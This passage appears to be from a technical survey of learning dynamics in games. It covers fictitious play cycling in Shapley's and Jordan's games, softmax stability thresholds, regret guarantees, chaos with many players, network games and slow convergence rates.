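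Run lengths that follow this rule eventually grow by a factor θ that solves θ³ = θ² + 1, which is about 1.466. Each full lap of six runs takes about 9.9 times as long as the previous lap. When a run ends, it makes up about 32% of all rounds so far, no matter how long the game has been played, so it still moves the averages a lot. In the limit, each player's average weight on each action swings between about 13% and 59%, and the NashConv of the averages stays near 0.28.

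Shapley's proof extends beyond these payoffs to a family of games with the same payoff ordering, and it still works if the players alternate or break ties differently. His game is also about as small as it could be, because FP converges in two-player games where one player has only two actions, apart from degenerate cases. *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers* (Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang, 2026) summarizes this convergence result, which assumes that players care only about average payoffs. The paper also constructs a game where one player has two actions and the other has three, and a continuous-time version of FP fails to converge because the two-action player weighs bad outcomes more heavily.

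### Starting points, and two players in lockstep

In Shapley's counterexample, the players start from particular actions. *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (Ganzfried, 2022) instead started them from random mixed strategies in one representative game of Shapley's family. From these starts, FP converged to the Nash equilibrium about a third of the time.

This seems to conflict with results on continuous-time FP, in which players adjust constantly instead of once per round. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) reports that almost all continuous-time paths in Shapley's game end up on the six-sided cycle. The exceptions include paths on which the two players start and remain symmetric.

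At least part of the gap probably arises because two players can switch actions in the same round when play is discrete. Suppose player 1 starts with 1 and player 2 with 2. Both then switch together, from (1, 2) to (2, 3) to (3, 1) and back to (1, 2). After the first few rounds, each pair of actions lasts exactly three rounds, so the averages approach the uniform equilibrium. Random mixed starts can also keep the players in step. This happens if each starting mixture counts as one round of play and the two mixtures rank the actions in matching order.

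When play converges this way, the players visit only the three pairs that give both of them a payoff of 0. Each player could have averaged 1/3 by sticking to any one number, so CCEDist is 2/3 even as NashConv goes to 0. If Ganzfried's successful runs were of this kind, the players found the equilibrium frequencies but had an average payoff of 0.

Hopkins (2008) and co-authors study players who give recent rounds more weight, which can also make the averages look better. The runs then stop getting longer, and the long-run average of play often converges while the players' strategies and beliefs keep cycling. In Shapley's game, symmetry makes the average over one lap of the cycle uniform, so an experimenter who looked only at long-run frequencies would mistake the cycle for the equilibrium. In other games, the average over a lap can be quite far from a Nash equilibrium.

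### Jordan's three-player matching pennies

In Jordan's game, three players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants not to match player 1. Each player earns 1 for getting what they want and −1 otherwise.

No combination of fixed choices satisfies everyone, because if player 1 matches player 2 and player 2 matches player 3, then player 3 matches player 1, which player 3 wants to avoid. Nor can only some of them randomise. If one player always plays heads, the player whose payoff depends on that choice has a single best response, and so does the next player, so all three choices are fixed. All three must therefore randomise. A player is willing to randomise only if the player they are trying to match or mismatch is equally likely to play heads or tails, so in the only equilibrium each player chooses heads or tails with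 equal probability.

Suppose all three start with heads and FP players again keep their current action when there is a tie. Player 3 switches to tails first, then player 2, then player 1, then player 3 switches back, and so on. The runs without a switch last 1, 2, 4, 8, 14, 24, 40 and 66 rounds. From the fourth on, each run is two rounds longer than the previous two combined, so the growth factor approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618. The share of past rounds in which each player chose heads eventually swings between about 19% and 81%.

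With three players, FP usually has two versions, depending on whether a player averages the others' play jointly or separately. The two are equivalent in Jordan's game because each player's payoff depends on only one opponent's action besides their own. The cycling therefore isn't caused by players missing a correlation between their opponents.

### How much randomness a ring of players needs

Stochastic fictitious play (SFP) replaces the exact best response with a softmax. In Jordan's game, the quantal response equilibrium is the same as the Nash equilibrium at any temperature τ, with every player mixing 50:50. This is because a player who expects the others to mix 50:50 is indifferent between the two actions, and the softmax then gives them equal probability. Raising τ therefore doesn't move the equilibrium away from Nash, and the only question is whether play returns to it after a small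 disturbance.

Let pᵢ be the share of heads in player i's past play. If player 1 expects player 2 to play heads with probability s, heads pays 2s − 1 and tails pays 1 − 2s, a difference of 4s − 2. The softmax response is

$$h(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(4s-2)/\tau}}$$

Its slope at s = 1/2 is 1/τ. At τ = 0.5, a player who sees 51% heads responds with about 52% heads, so each player deviates from 50% about twice as far as the player they watch.

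Now put n players in a ring, where each wants to match the next one, except that the last wants to mismatch the first. Write δᵢ for the small deviation pᵢ − 1/2. If time is measured on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling of the number of rounds takes equally long, the averages change according to

$$\dot\delta_i = -\delta_i + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\delta_{i+1} \quad (i<n), \qquad \dot\delta_n = -\delta_n - \frac{1}{\tau}\,\delta_1$$

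To solve this, look for deviations that get multiplied by the same complex number z from each player to the next and grow at rate λ. Substituting gives λ = −1 + z/τ. One trip round the ring has to reverse the sign, because of the player who mismatches, so zⁿ = −1. The solution with the largest real part is z = e^{iπ/n}, whose real part is cos(π/n). Deviations therefore die out only if

$$\tau > \cos(\pi/n)$$

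For two players the threshold is 0, since this is ordinary matching pennies, a zero-sum game. For three it is 0.5.

Longer rings are harder to stabilise because the sign reversal is spread evenly over the n links, so each player lags the player they watch by an angle of π/n. With three players, the lag is 60 degrees of the cycle, and only half of the response (the cosine of 60 degrees) pushes the deviation further out. With seven players, the lag is about 26 degrees and the fraction is 90%.

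| Players in the ring | Temperature needed | At τ = 1, how many times longer the history must get to halve a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.81 | about 38 |
| 7 | 0.90 | about 1,100 |

The last column follows from the same formula, because deviations shrink in proportion to t raised to the power −(1 − cos(π/n)/τ). So even when the temperature is high enough for SFP to converge in principle, SFP with seven players may be too slow to be useful. The column assumes that players average their probabilities. If they average sampled actions instead, sampling noise adds to the deviations.

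The calculation only covers small deviations, but for three players it can be checked against a stronger result. Benaïm and Hirsch (1999), in *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games*, study FP when random shocks disturb the payoffs. They prove that three players' averages converge to the coin-toss equilibrium with probability 1, from any start, if the probability density of the difference between the two actions' shocks stays below 1/2. For the shocks that produce a softmax, that density peaks at 1/(4τ), so the condition holds exactly when τ is above 0.5. They also prove that with sufficiently small shocks, the averages have zero probability of converging to the equilibrium and end up on a closed loop instead.

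The cycling depends on player 3 wanting to mismatch. If player 3 also wanted to match, the game would be one of the three-player coordination games for which Benaïm and Hirsch prove that the averages almost surely converge to an equilibrium, under mild conditions on the shocks.

The same method shows that the equilibrium of Shapley's game is stable under SFP if τ is above 1/6. The threshold for Jordan's game is 1/4 if its payoffs are also 0 and 1. The requirement on τ changes in larger networks, and softmax learning can become chaotic.

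### No uncoupled rule always finds a Nash equilibrium

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) prove in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no *uncoupled* learning rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if the way a player adjusts depends on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. FP, SFP and most other learning methods are uncoupled. The theorem does not assume that players try to do well, so it also covers rules that have nothing to do with best responses.

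Their proof uses Jordan's game with player 2's heads and tails relabeled, so that each player wants to mismatch the next. A successful mismatch pays 1, except that player i gets aᵢ, a number close to 1, for playing heads against tails. In equilibrium, each player's probability of heads must make the player trying to mismatch them indifferent between heads and tails. Player 3 is trying to mismatch player 1, so player 1 plays heads with probability a₃/(1 + a₃), which does not depend on player 1's own payoffs.

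1. Change a₃ slightly. The equilibrium moves to (y, 1/2, 1/2) for some y near 1/2. A rule that always finds the equilibrium must leave player 1 at rest there.
2. Player 1's rule cannot depend on a₃. So player 1 must also be at rest at (y, 1/2, 1/2) in the original game, for every y near 1/2. When the other two toss fair coins, nothing brings player 1 back to a fair coin.
3. The same goes for players 2 and 3. In the matrix that describes how small deviations evolve, all the diagonal entries are therefore 0, and so is their sum.
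4. That sum equals the sum of the growth rates of the deviations. If the equilibrium were stable, all the rates would have negative real parts and the sum would be negative, which is a contradiction.

SFP is uncoupled and does reach the equilibrium of Jordan's game when τ is high enough. The theorem does not rule this out because SFP fails step 1. Softmax always pulls players towards 50:50, which stabilises play. That is the equilibrium in Jordan's original game but not in nearby games, where the pull also shifts the point at which play settles. If a₃ is 2, the equilibrium shares of heads are (67%, 50%, 50%), but SFP at τ = 0.5 settles at about (60%, 40%, 60%), with a NashConv of about 0.24.

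The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules that depend only on current strategies. Hart and Mas-Colell also mention random uncoupled rules that are close to Nash equilibrium most of the time but keep leaving it. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) studies random rules in more detail.

Extra memory can also help players reach equilibrium. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2025), each player keeps additional internal variables, for example to forecast where payoffs are heading. Toonsi and Shamma show that for any finite game with an isolated equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, some rule of this kind converges to that equilibrium from nearby starting points. They also construct pairs of games, differing in who plays against whom, where any rule that can learn one game's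 equilibrium cannot learn the other's, so the rule has to suit the game. Some equilibria can be learned only by rules whose internal variables are themselves unstable, which makes those rules odd models of how anyone learns.

*Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) proves a related negative result for learning rules that follow the payoff gradient with extra linear terms. For every such rule, there is a version of Jordan's game whose equilibrium is unstable under it. The versions differ only in a factor μ that multiplies player 1's payoffs, which changes neither the best responses nor the equilibrium. The same factor also changes the three-player threshold for SFP in the ring calculation, which becomes 0.5 times the cube root of μ, so making player 1's payoffs eight times as large doubles the temperature the players need.

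### The guarantee that survives: low regret

Even when the averages never settle, FP players usually have little regret. After run 10 of Shapley's game, player 1 has earned 112 in 282 rounds and could have earned 117 by always playing 2. Player 2 has earned 170 and could have earned 175. Their regrets total 10, so CCEDist is 10/282, about 0.035, while the NashConv of the averages is 0.30. Each run adds only a few points of regret, and the runs keep getting longer, so CCEDist goes to 0.

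In continuous time, each player's average regret under FP goes to 0 in every game, so the joint history of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs). Anthony and colleagues give a short proof for any number of players, extending earlier results for two. Fix one player, and let U_a(t) be the total that action a would have earned up to time t against what the others did. FP plays the action with the highest U_a(t), so this highest total grows at the same rate as the player's own earnings. The player's regret is the difference between them, so it stays constant, and its average over time goes to 0.

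The proof assumes nothing about how the other players behave. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk also stress that a player who follows continuous FP has no lasting regret whatever the opponents do. With three or more players, however, the player has to respond to the others' *joint* past play, because the totals U_a depend on which opposing actions occurred together. The argument therefore fails for players who average each opponent separately, unless payoffs are sums of two-player contests.

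For softmax responses, apply the same argument to payoffs plus the bonus for randomness, τ times the entropy of the player's strategy. The softmax response maximises the sum, so regret measured in payoff plus bonus also stays bounded by some constant K. A single fixed action collects no bonus, and with m actions the player collects at most τ ln m per unit of time. If E(T) is what the player has actually earned by time T, then for every action a

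$$U_a(T) \;\le\; E(T) + \tau\,T\ln m + K$$

Dividing by T shows that average regret ends up no higher than τ ln m, which is also the bound on the payoff a single softmax response loses. In three-player Blotto with 66 allocations per player, CCEDist therefore ends up no higher than 1.26 at τ = 0.1 and 0.13 at τ = 0.01.

The argument for exact FP fails in discrete rounds because the action that leads at the start of a round may not lead at the end. This is how the two players in the earlier game with actions A and B can keep switching together and never earn anything. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk give a similar game with payoffs of 1 and √2, in which exact ties never occur, so no tie-breaking rule can help the players.

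Softening the best responses fixes this. If the noise shrinks at a suitable rate, smoothed fictitious play (SFP) has no regret even in discrete time. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), for any number of players, the joint history of SFP is within ε of a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) after a number of rounds proportional to (ln m)/ε², where m is the number of actions per player. Going from 66 actions to 3,003 only about doubles the number of rounds.

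### Why a coarse correlated equilibrium may not be worth much

In a CCE, players gain nothing by committing in advance to one action, but they may gain a lot by reacting to current play. In run 10 of Shapley's game, player 1 plays 3 for 98 rounds in a row while the opponent plays 2. Player 1 could earn 1 per round by switching to 2, but doesn't because the average still favours 3. The CCE condition compares player 1's total only with what a constant action would have earned over the whole history, and by that standard player 1 has done about as well as possible.

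A CCE can even consist entirely of actions that no sensible player would choose. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk describe a game along these lines. Two players earn 1 each if they go to the same one of two places, and each can also pay a fee of 0.4 that brings no benefit. Suppose a coordinator tosses a coin to pick the place and has both players pay the fee, so each earns 0.6. A player who opted out and always went to one of the places without paying would meet the other only half the time and earn 0.5. Neither player gains by opting out, so this is a CCE.

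FP players would never pay the fee, because paying it is never a best response. The regret-based rules that Viossat and Zapechelnyuk study also stop paying it in the long run, so a learning method can do better than the CCE guarantee alone. But these rules do no better than FP in Shapley's game, where they almost surely approach either the Nash equilibrium or the same six-sided cycle.

The cycle can give players higher payoffs than the equilibrium. In Shapley's game, one of the two players receives 1 in every round, and each player's average payoff moves between about 0.41 and 0.59, compared with 0.33 at the Nash equilibrium. *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* (Ostrovski and van Strien, 2013) shows that this is common in two-player games, and that examples where the equilibrium gives higher payoffs are comparatively rare.

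Yet the comparison depends partly on features of the game that don't affect play. Adding a bonus to all of player 1's payoffs against one of player 2's actions changes player 1's income but none of player 1's best responses. Ostrovski and van Strien prove that changes of this kind, combined with rescaling, can turn any two-player game whose only equilibrium mixes over all actions into one where both players earn more under FP than at the equilibrium. The higher income in Shapley's game is therefore not evidence that cycling is a good way to learn.

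## Softmax learning with many players: how much randomness stability requires

Softmax players settle at the equilibrium of Jordan's game only if the temperature τ is above 0.5. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) drew games at random to study how much randomness players typically need to settle. The amount rises with the number of players, and competitive players with less randomness than this usually end up in chaos. Much of the apparent disagreement with later work on players who interact only with their neighbours comes from the units in which each paper measures payoffs.

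### Scores that fade

Each player keeps a score Q for every action and plays a softmax of the scores:

$$Q_a(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_a(t) + u_a(t), \qquad P_a(t) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_a(t)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_b(t)}}$$

Here u_a(t) is the average payoff action a would earn against the others' current strategies. The memory loss α is the share of the old score that a player forgets each round, and the intensity of choice β sets how strongly the player favours actions with high scores.

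Suppose one action's payoff is always 1 higher than another's. Its lead in score grows until forgetting cancels the gain, at a lead of 1/α. The player then chooses it e^(β/α) times as often as the other action, just as a softmax response would at temperature τ = α/β. If play settles, it therefore settles at a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) with that temperature. At β = 0.05 and α = 0.1, τ is 2 and the player chooses the better action 1.65 times as often. Lowering α to 0.01 reduces τ to 0.2 and raises the factor to 148.

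In stochastic fictitious play (SFP), players adjust more and more slowly, but with fading scores they adjust at a constant pace. When the steps are small, an equilibrium is stable under both rules at the same temperatures, because the same analysis of small deviations applies to both.

### Fixed points, cycles and chaos

Sanders and colleagues draw payoffs from a normal distribution with variance 1, independently for each combination of actions. Within a combination, any two players' payoffs have correlation Γ/(n−1), where n is the number of players. The players' payoffs always sum to zero at Γ = −1, are unrelated at Γ = 0, and are identical at Γ = n−1.

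Larger games blur the differences between actions. If three players with 20 actions each play at random, an action's average payoff is a mean over 400 combinations, so averages differ between actions by only about a twentieth as much as single payoffs do. Sanders and colleagues therefore scale β up as the game grows. This amounts to measuring the temperature against the spread of the average payoffs. With m actions per player, the scaled temperature is

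$$T = \tau\sqrt{m^{\,n-1}}$$

Their example runs with three players, 20 actions and Γ = −0.5 show how play changes as T falls:

| Scaled temperature T | What play does |
|---|---|
| 2 | Settles at a fixed point |
| 0.76 | Repeats a long, complicated cycle |
| 0.74 | Chaos that involves few dimensions |
| 0.2 | Chaos that involves many dimensions |

In the last case, a player goes for long stretches almost never using an action, then uses it often. The probability of playing that action can vary by a factor of up to 10²⁰.

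When payoffs are positively correlated, chaos is rare. At low T, players usually settle at one of several fixed points, and which one depends on where they start.

In the preprint version, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) followed each run for up to 500,000 steps and counted it as chaotic if it had neither stopped changing nor begun to repeat. This test mislabels a few runs, because some look chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settle. They also computed how fast nearby paths separate, the standard test for chaos. They say that most of the complex behaviour was chaotic by this test, but they left these results out because of numerical problems.

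Simulations could cover only small games: two players with 50 actions, three with 12, four with 6 and five with 4. For larger games Sanders and colleagues used a method from the physics of disordered materials, which describes typical behaviour as the number of actions goes to infinity. For unrelated payoffs, it predicts that play settles at a unique fixed point if

$$T > \sqrt{e\,(n-1)}$$

This gives 1.65 for two players, 2.33 for three and 4.95 for ten. For competitive games (Γ below 0) the boundary is lower, but it approaches the same value as the number of players grows. At any fixed T, adding enough players makes learning unstable, though a high enough T restores stability for any given number of players.

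The prediction fits the two-player simulations well. With five players and four actions, learning settled at lower temperatures than predicted, probably because the prediction assumes infinitely many actions and four is far from that limit. The claim about large numbers of players therefore rests on a non-rigorous calculation rather than on simulations.

### Why zero-sum games lose their protection

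In two-player zero-sum random games, chaos appears only in the limit as T goes to 0, so any fixed amount of randomness is enough to prevent it. With more than two players, chaos appears over a range of T that widens as players are added.

The zero-sum condition restricts two-player games much more than three-player games. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has no choices and receives minus the sum of the others' payoffs. If the original two players play Shapley's game, learning is still unstable when τ is below 1/6.

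Convergence is guaranteed again when payoffs are also sums of two-player contests. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) proves that in zero-sum games of this form, softmax learners with any positive temperatures converge to a unique QRE from any start that gives every action some probability, however many players there are. The bystander's payoff does not fit this form, because it depends on what the other two do together. The theorem requires every player to randomise, and if some use exact best responses, play can end in a cycle.

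### Players with aligned interests

Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games*, extended the calculation to positively correlated payoffs. Writing c for the correlation between two players' payoffs, they found that the critical temperature approaches a simple formula as players are added:

$$T_{\text{crit}} \approx (1+c)\sqrt{e\,(n-1)}$$

With identical payoffs (c = 1), players therefore need about twice as much randomness as in a zero-sum game with many players. The formula describes a pattern in the numerical solutions, which assume that a small share of actions, around 1% or less, drops out of play as the number of actions grows. Simulations only partly confirm that assumption. In simulated games with two, three and five players, the predicted boundary was roughly right but again too high for nearly unrelated payoffs.

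Below the critical temperature, players in competitive games may fail to settle. Players with aligned interests still settle, but where they settle may depend on where they start. Raising the temperature to the critical level makes the outcome unique, but that outcome can be worse than the best one possible at a lower temperature.

However, these calculations assume that players adjust in small steps. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) prove in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* that a large, diverse population can behave chaotically when everyone learns at once, despite strongly aligned interests. The chaos makes the socially best equilibria unstable and lowers everyone's payoff, even though the population's average behaviour converges over time.

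### When players interact only with their neighbours

In the random games, every player's payoff depends on what everybody does. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, studied games on a network instead, where each link joins two players who play a two-player game. Each player uses one strategy in all their games and adds up the payoffs. The learning rule, which they call Q-learning, is the same apart from a constant factor, and they call the temperature the exploration rate.

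If the two players on a link have payoff matrices A and B, the size of A + Bᵀ measures how far their payoffs are from cancelling out. Let σ be the largest such size in the network (the spectral norm, which is the most a matrix can stretch a vector), and let d be the largest number of neighbours any player has. Learning then converges to a unique QRE from any start that gives every action some probability if

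$$\tau > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\, d$$

The stability condition does not include the number of players n directly, but n can affect d, which is 2 in a ring of any length and n−1 in a fully connected network. If every link is a zero-sum game, σ is 0 and any positive temperature is enough for stability.

The proof treats softmax players as exact maximisers who also get a bonus for randomness. The bonus pulls each player back towards one point with a strength of at least τ, while reactions between neighbours can push players apart with a strength of at most ½σd. If τ > ½σd, there is only one resting point, and all paths lead to it.

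The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the previous section's matching-pennies game on a ring of n ≥ 3 players, σ and d are both 2, so the condition requires τ > 2. But the exact threshold near the equilibrium is cos(π/n), which is always below 1.

Hussain and colleagues tested 15 players on a version of Shapley's game, for which σ is 2. The condition guarantees convergence above τ = 2 in a ring and above τ = 14 in a fully connected network. In simulations, play settled at a lower temperature in the ring than in the full network. In a near-zero-sum version of rock-paper-scissors, with σ at least 40 times smaller, play settled with much less randomness in both networks.

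They then measured the lowest temperature at which learning settled from all ten random starts, for different numbers of players. This temperature stayed flat in the ring, rose in proportion to the number of players in the fully connected network, and rose more slowly in a star, where one central player is linked to all the others. The star's centre has n−1 neighbours, but when every link carries the same game, Hussain and colleagues can replace d by the largest eigenvalue of the network's link matrix, which for a star is only √(n−1), or about 3.7 with 15 players.

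*Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to networks with random links, where the temperature that guarantees convergence depends on the expected number of neighbours. For example, 200 players who each have a 5% chance of being linked to any other have about ten neighbours on average, as do 20 players with a chance of about 50%. In simulations, learning settled with 200 players in sparse networks even at low exploration rates. Leonte and colleagues contrast this with the random games, where learning at low exploration rates failed with as few as five players.

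### Comparing the results in the same units

A softmax response depends only on payoffs divided by τ, so doubling every payoff and doubling τ leaves play unchanged. A claim that players need a higher temperature in larger games is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how payoffs change with size. The same results look very different under different conventions:

| Game | Held fixed as players are added | Temperature needed |
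|---|---|---|
| Random game, scaled | Spread of average payoffs across actions | Rises like √n |
| Random game, unscaled | Variance of each single payoff | Falls |
| Full network, payoffs summed | Payoff from each link | Rises like n |
| Full network, payoffs averaged over neighbours | Size of a player's total payoff | Stays flat |
| Ring | Payoff from each link | Stays flat |

For example, in random games with 20 actions and unrelated payoffs of variance 1, undoing the scaling in the formula of Sanders and colleagues gives a required τ of about 0.37 for two players, 0.12 for three and 0.008 for five. The required τ falls because averaging over more opponents shrinks the differences between actions faster than instability grows. In a full network, dividing each player's payoff by the number of neighbours removes the growth.

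But part of the difference does not depend on units. Suppose all of a player's opponents shift their strategies slightly. In a random game, each shift changes the player's payoffs in an unrelated direction, so the n−1 changes add up to about √(n−1) times a single one. If every link in a full network carries the same game, the changes can all point the same way and add up to n−1 times a single one. In a ring, each player has only two opponents, so only two changes add up, however many players there are.

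For random games, we can measure randomness independently of units by how evenly players spread their choices at the stability boundary. In the solution for unrelated payoffs with n players, the log-probabilities of actions have a standard deviation of 1/√(n−1) at this boundary. With two players, an action one standard deviation above the median is 2.7 times as likely as the median action. This ratio falls to 1.65 with five players and 1.1 with 101. So when everybody affects everybody in an unstructured way, adding players forces play towards uniform randomness. A sparse network avoids this because each new player does not affect most others' payoffs.

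### Mixed equilibria that smoothed learning can reach

Softmax players can reach the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies at any temperature, but not that of Jordan's game. So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, work out what separates the two kinds of mixed equilibrium. Their players move a fraction η of the way towards a smoothed response in every round:

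$$x(t) = (1-\eta)\,x(t-1) + \eta\,\Phi^\tau\big(x(t-1)\big)$$

Here x(t) denotes all players' strategies in round t, and Φ^τ gives the smoothed responses to them. Softmax is one of many kinds of smoothing that So and Ma allow.

Near an equilibrium, a matrix J describes how each player's incentives change when the others change strategy. As in the proof by Hart and Mas-Colell, its eigenvalues sum to zero, so if one has a negative real part, another must have a positive one, which pushes play away from the equilibrium. Play avoids this only if every eigenvalue is purely imaginary, in which case incentives make players circle the equilibrium without moving closer or farther away. So and Ma call an equilibrium uniformly stable if the eigenvalues remain purely imaginary however each player smooths their responses. Fully mixed equilibria of two-player zero-sum games are uniformly stable, but those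 of Jordan's game and Shapley's game are not.

When play only circles, even a little smoothing pulls it inwards, provided that the steps are small. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, J contributes eigenvalues of ±i/τ, so each round multiplies a small deviation by a factor of size

$$\sqrt{(1-\eta)^2 + \eta^2/\tau^2}$$

This is below 1 only if η is less than 2τ²/(1+τ²), which is about 0.02 at τ = 0.1 and 0.0002 at τ = 0.01. Cutting the temperature tenfold makes the largest safe step about a hundred times smaller.

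So and Ma prove the general version. If a game has only one equilibrium and everything near it passes the same test, players who start close enough converge to the smoothed equilibrium at any low temperature τ, with η proportional to τ². The number of rounds needed grows roughly like 1/τ², and the distance from the smoothed equilibrium to the Nash equilibrium shrinks in proportion to τ, so the error after t rounds is of order 1/√t.

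So and Ma prove that if an equilibrium fails the test, at least one form of smoothing stays unstable at low temperatures, whatever η is. They expect this to hold for almost all forms but have not proved it.

The test is also relevant to whether an equilibrium is good for the players. In the earlier game where two players get 1 if they choose different actions and 0 otherwise, each earns 0.5 at the mixed equilibrium. If player 1 leans towards A and player 2 towards B, both earn more, and each has a reason to lean further. Softmax players therefore leave the mixed equilibrium when τ is below 0.5 and end up near a pure one, where they earn almost twice as much. By contrast, So and Ma prove that no small joint change of strategy makes everyone better off at a locally uniformly stable equilibrium.

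This guarantee does not cover effects a player has on others' payoffs that leave their best responses unchanged. In matching pennies, for example, giving each player a bonus of 3 whenever the *other* plays heads does not change the learning. The 50:50 equilibrium still passes the test, with each player earning 1.5 on average, but both would earn more if they always played heads, with one getting 4 and the other 2. "Collectively rational" in the paper's title therefore applies only to the part of each player's payoff that depends on their own choice.

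The converse of the theorem is also false. In Jordan's game, the product of the three players' gains from a joint deviation is never positive, so they cannot all gain at once, yet the equilibrium fails the test. Learning can therefore be unstable around an equilibrium even when no joint deviation would benefit every player.

### The price of more randomness

A higher temperature can make learning settle, but it usually moves the resting point away from Nash. Hussain and colleagues give the exact distance. At a QRE π, a player who switched to a best response would gain

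$$\tau\Big(\ln \max_a \pi(a) - \sum_a \pi(a)\ln \pi(a)\Big)$$

The bracket is 0 if the player mixes uniformly. Hussain and colleagues also compute its largest possible value with m actions, which is 0.28 for two actions. For the 66 allocations of the smallest Blotto game it is about 2.33, a little over half the simpler bound ln m. A player in that game at τ = 0.1 can therefore lose at most 0.23 by playing a softmax response.

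This loss does not appear in the network versions of Shapley's game and rock-paper-scissors. Their uniform strategies are a Nash equilibrium at every temperature, so players who settle on them lose nothing, and the experiments test only whether players settle.

To bring play closer to a Nash equilibrium in other games, Hussain and colleagues start at a temperature high enough for convergence. They then repeatedly lower the temperature of the player with the most to gain from switching, until learning no longer settles, and keep the last stable point. They found that this worked in tests on 500 random ring games with 15 players and two actions each. The scheme needs a coordinator who can see every player's possible gain, so the players no longer learn entirely on their own.

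In random games where everyone affects everyone, players must give up more payoff to reach stability as their number grows. At the stability boundary for unrelated payoffs, the solution of Sanders and colleagues implies that a softmax player earns 1/√(n−1) standard deviations more than the average action, which is 0.71 with three players and 0.33 with ten. The best of 20 actions is about 1.87 standard deviations above the average, so ten players who randomise just enough to settle get less than a fifth of the advantage of a best response.

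## Zero-sum and potential games: guaranteed convergence that can be extremely slow

Even without added randomness, exact fictitious play (FP) always approaches Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in potential games, whereas in Shapley's and Jordan's games it can cycle forever. But these guarantees put no useful limit on how long convergence takes, and researchers have built both zero-sum and potential games in which FP is extremely slow.

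### Robinson's theorem and Karlin's conjecture

Robinson's 1951 theorem covers every two-player zero-sum game, from any starting actions and with ties broken in any way. The NashConv of the players' averages always goes to 0. Her proof removes one action at a time, and it implies a rate. If the players have m and n actions, NashConv after t rounds is at most a constant times

$$t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$$

If each player has ten actions, the exponent is 1/18. If the constant were 1, this bound would allow FP up to 10³⁶ rounds to reach a NashConv of 0.01.

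In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that FP's NashConv falls like t^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game. With a constant of 1, players would need only 10,000 rounds to reach a NashConv of 0.01. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) gives some reasons to expect the conjecture to hold. Many other learning methods converge at this rate, including a variant of FP that adds random noise to the payoffs. In a continuous-time version of FP, NashConv falls even faster, like 1/t.

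Rock-paper-scissors fits the conjecture. An action's total is the amount it would have earned so far against the opponent's past play. FP players always choose the action with the highest total, and when both players have the same totals, NashConv is twice the highest total divided by t. In rock-paper-scissors an action earns 0 against itself, so while both players repeat the leading action, its total stays the same and another action's total catches up. The highest total therefore grows only when the players switch actions. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives exact formulas. The players repeat each action for runs of 1, 3, 5, 7 rounds and so on, so N runs take N² rounds, after which the highest total is about 2N/3. NashConv is thus about 4/(3√t), and it reaches 0.01 after roughly 17,800 rounds.

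Play converges more slowly than Karlin's rate only if players keep switching strategies often, even late in the process, so that the highest total grows faster than √t.

### How the conjecture fell

Daskalakis and Pan use a game in which both players name a number from 1 to n, and player 1 wins one point from player 2 if the numbers match. Player 1 therefore names the number that player 2 has chosen most often, and player 2 names the one that player 1 has chosen least often. There are many ties, and Daskalakis and Pan break each one in whatever way slows convergence.

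Suppose n = 3, player 1 has named all three numbers equally often, and player 2 has named 3 the most. Player 1 now repeats 3, while player 2 names 1 and 2 until its own three counts are equal. Player 1 has now named 3 so often that player 2 avoids it. Both players can then name only 1 and 2, replaying a slow run of the two-number game, until player 1's counts are equal again and the process restarts. Each replay adds to the lead built up by earlier ones. With n numbers the convergence rate is t^(−1/n), which gets slower as n grows.

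This refutes the conjecture only if an adversary may break ties. In 2021 Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved that fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/2) in the same games if each player breaks ties by a fixed order of preference. Daskalakis and Pan's simulations with random tie-breaking also suggested Karlin's rate.

Wang removed the ties with a ten-action game in which nine actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, with small payoffs between the copies. Both players choose the tenth action only in the first round, to set up the totals, and no tie occurs after that. While the players are in one copy, the totals in the next copy slowly rise until they are the largest. The players then move to that copy, starting at an earlier stage of rock-paper-scissors, where the runs are shorter. They therefore switch more often than they would in a single long game, and NashConv falls like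 t^(−1/3).

In Wang's simulation, NashConv is about 0.36 t^(−1/3) after t rounds, so reaching 0.001 takes around 50 million rounds. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors takes 1.8 million, so the slowdown is modest.

### Rewinding the game again and again

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (November 2026) showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that the exponent in the convergence rate can be arbitrarily small. For every k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player in which NashConv falls like t^(−1/k). As in Wang's game, the players make one prescribed opening move, and every later best response is unique.

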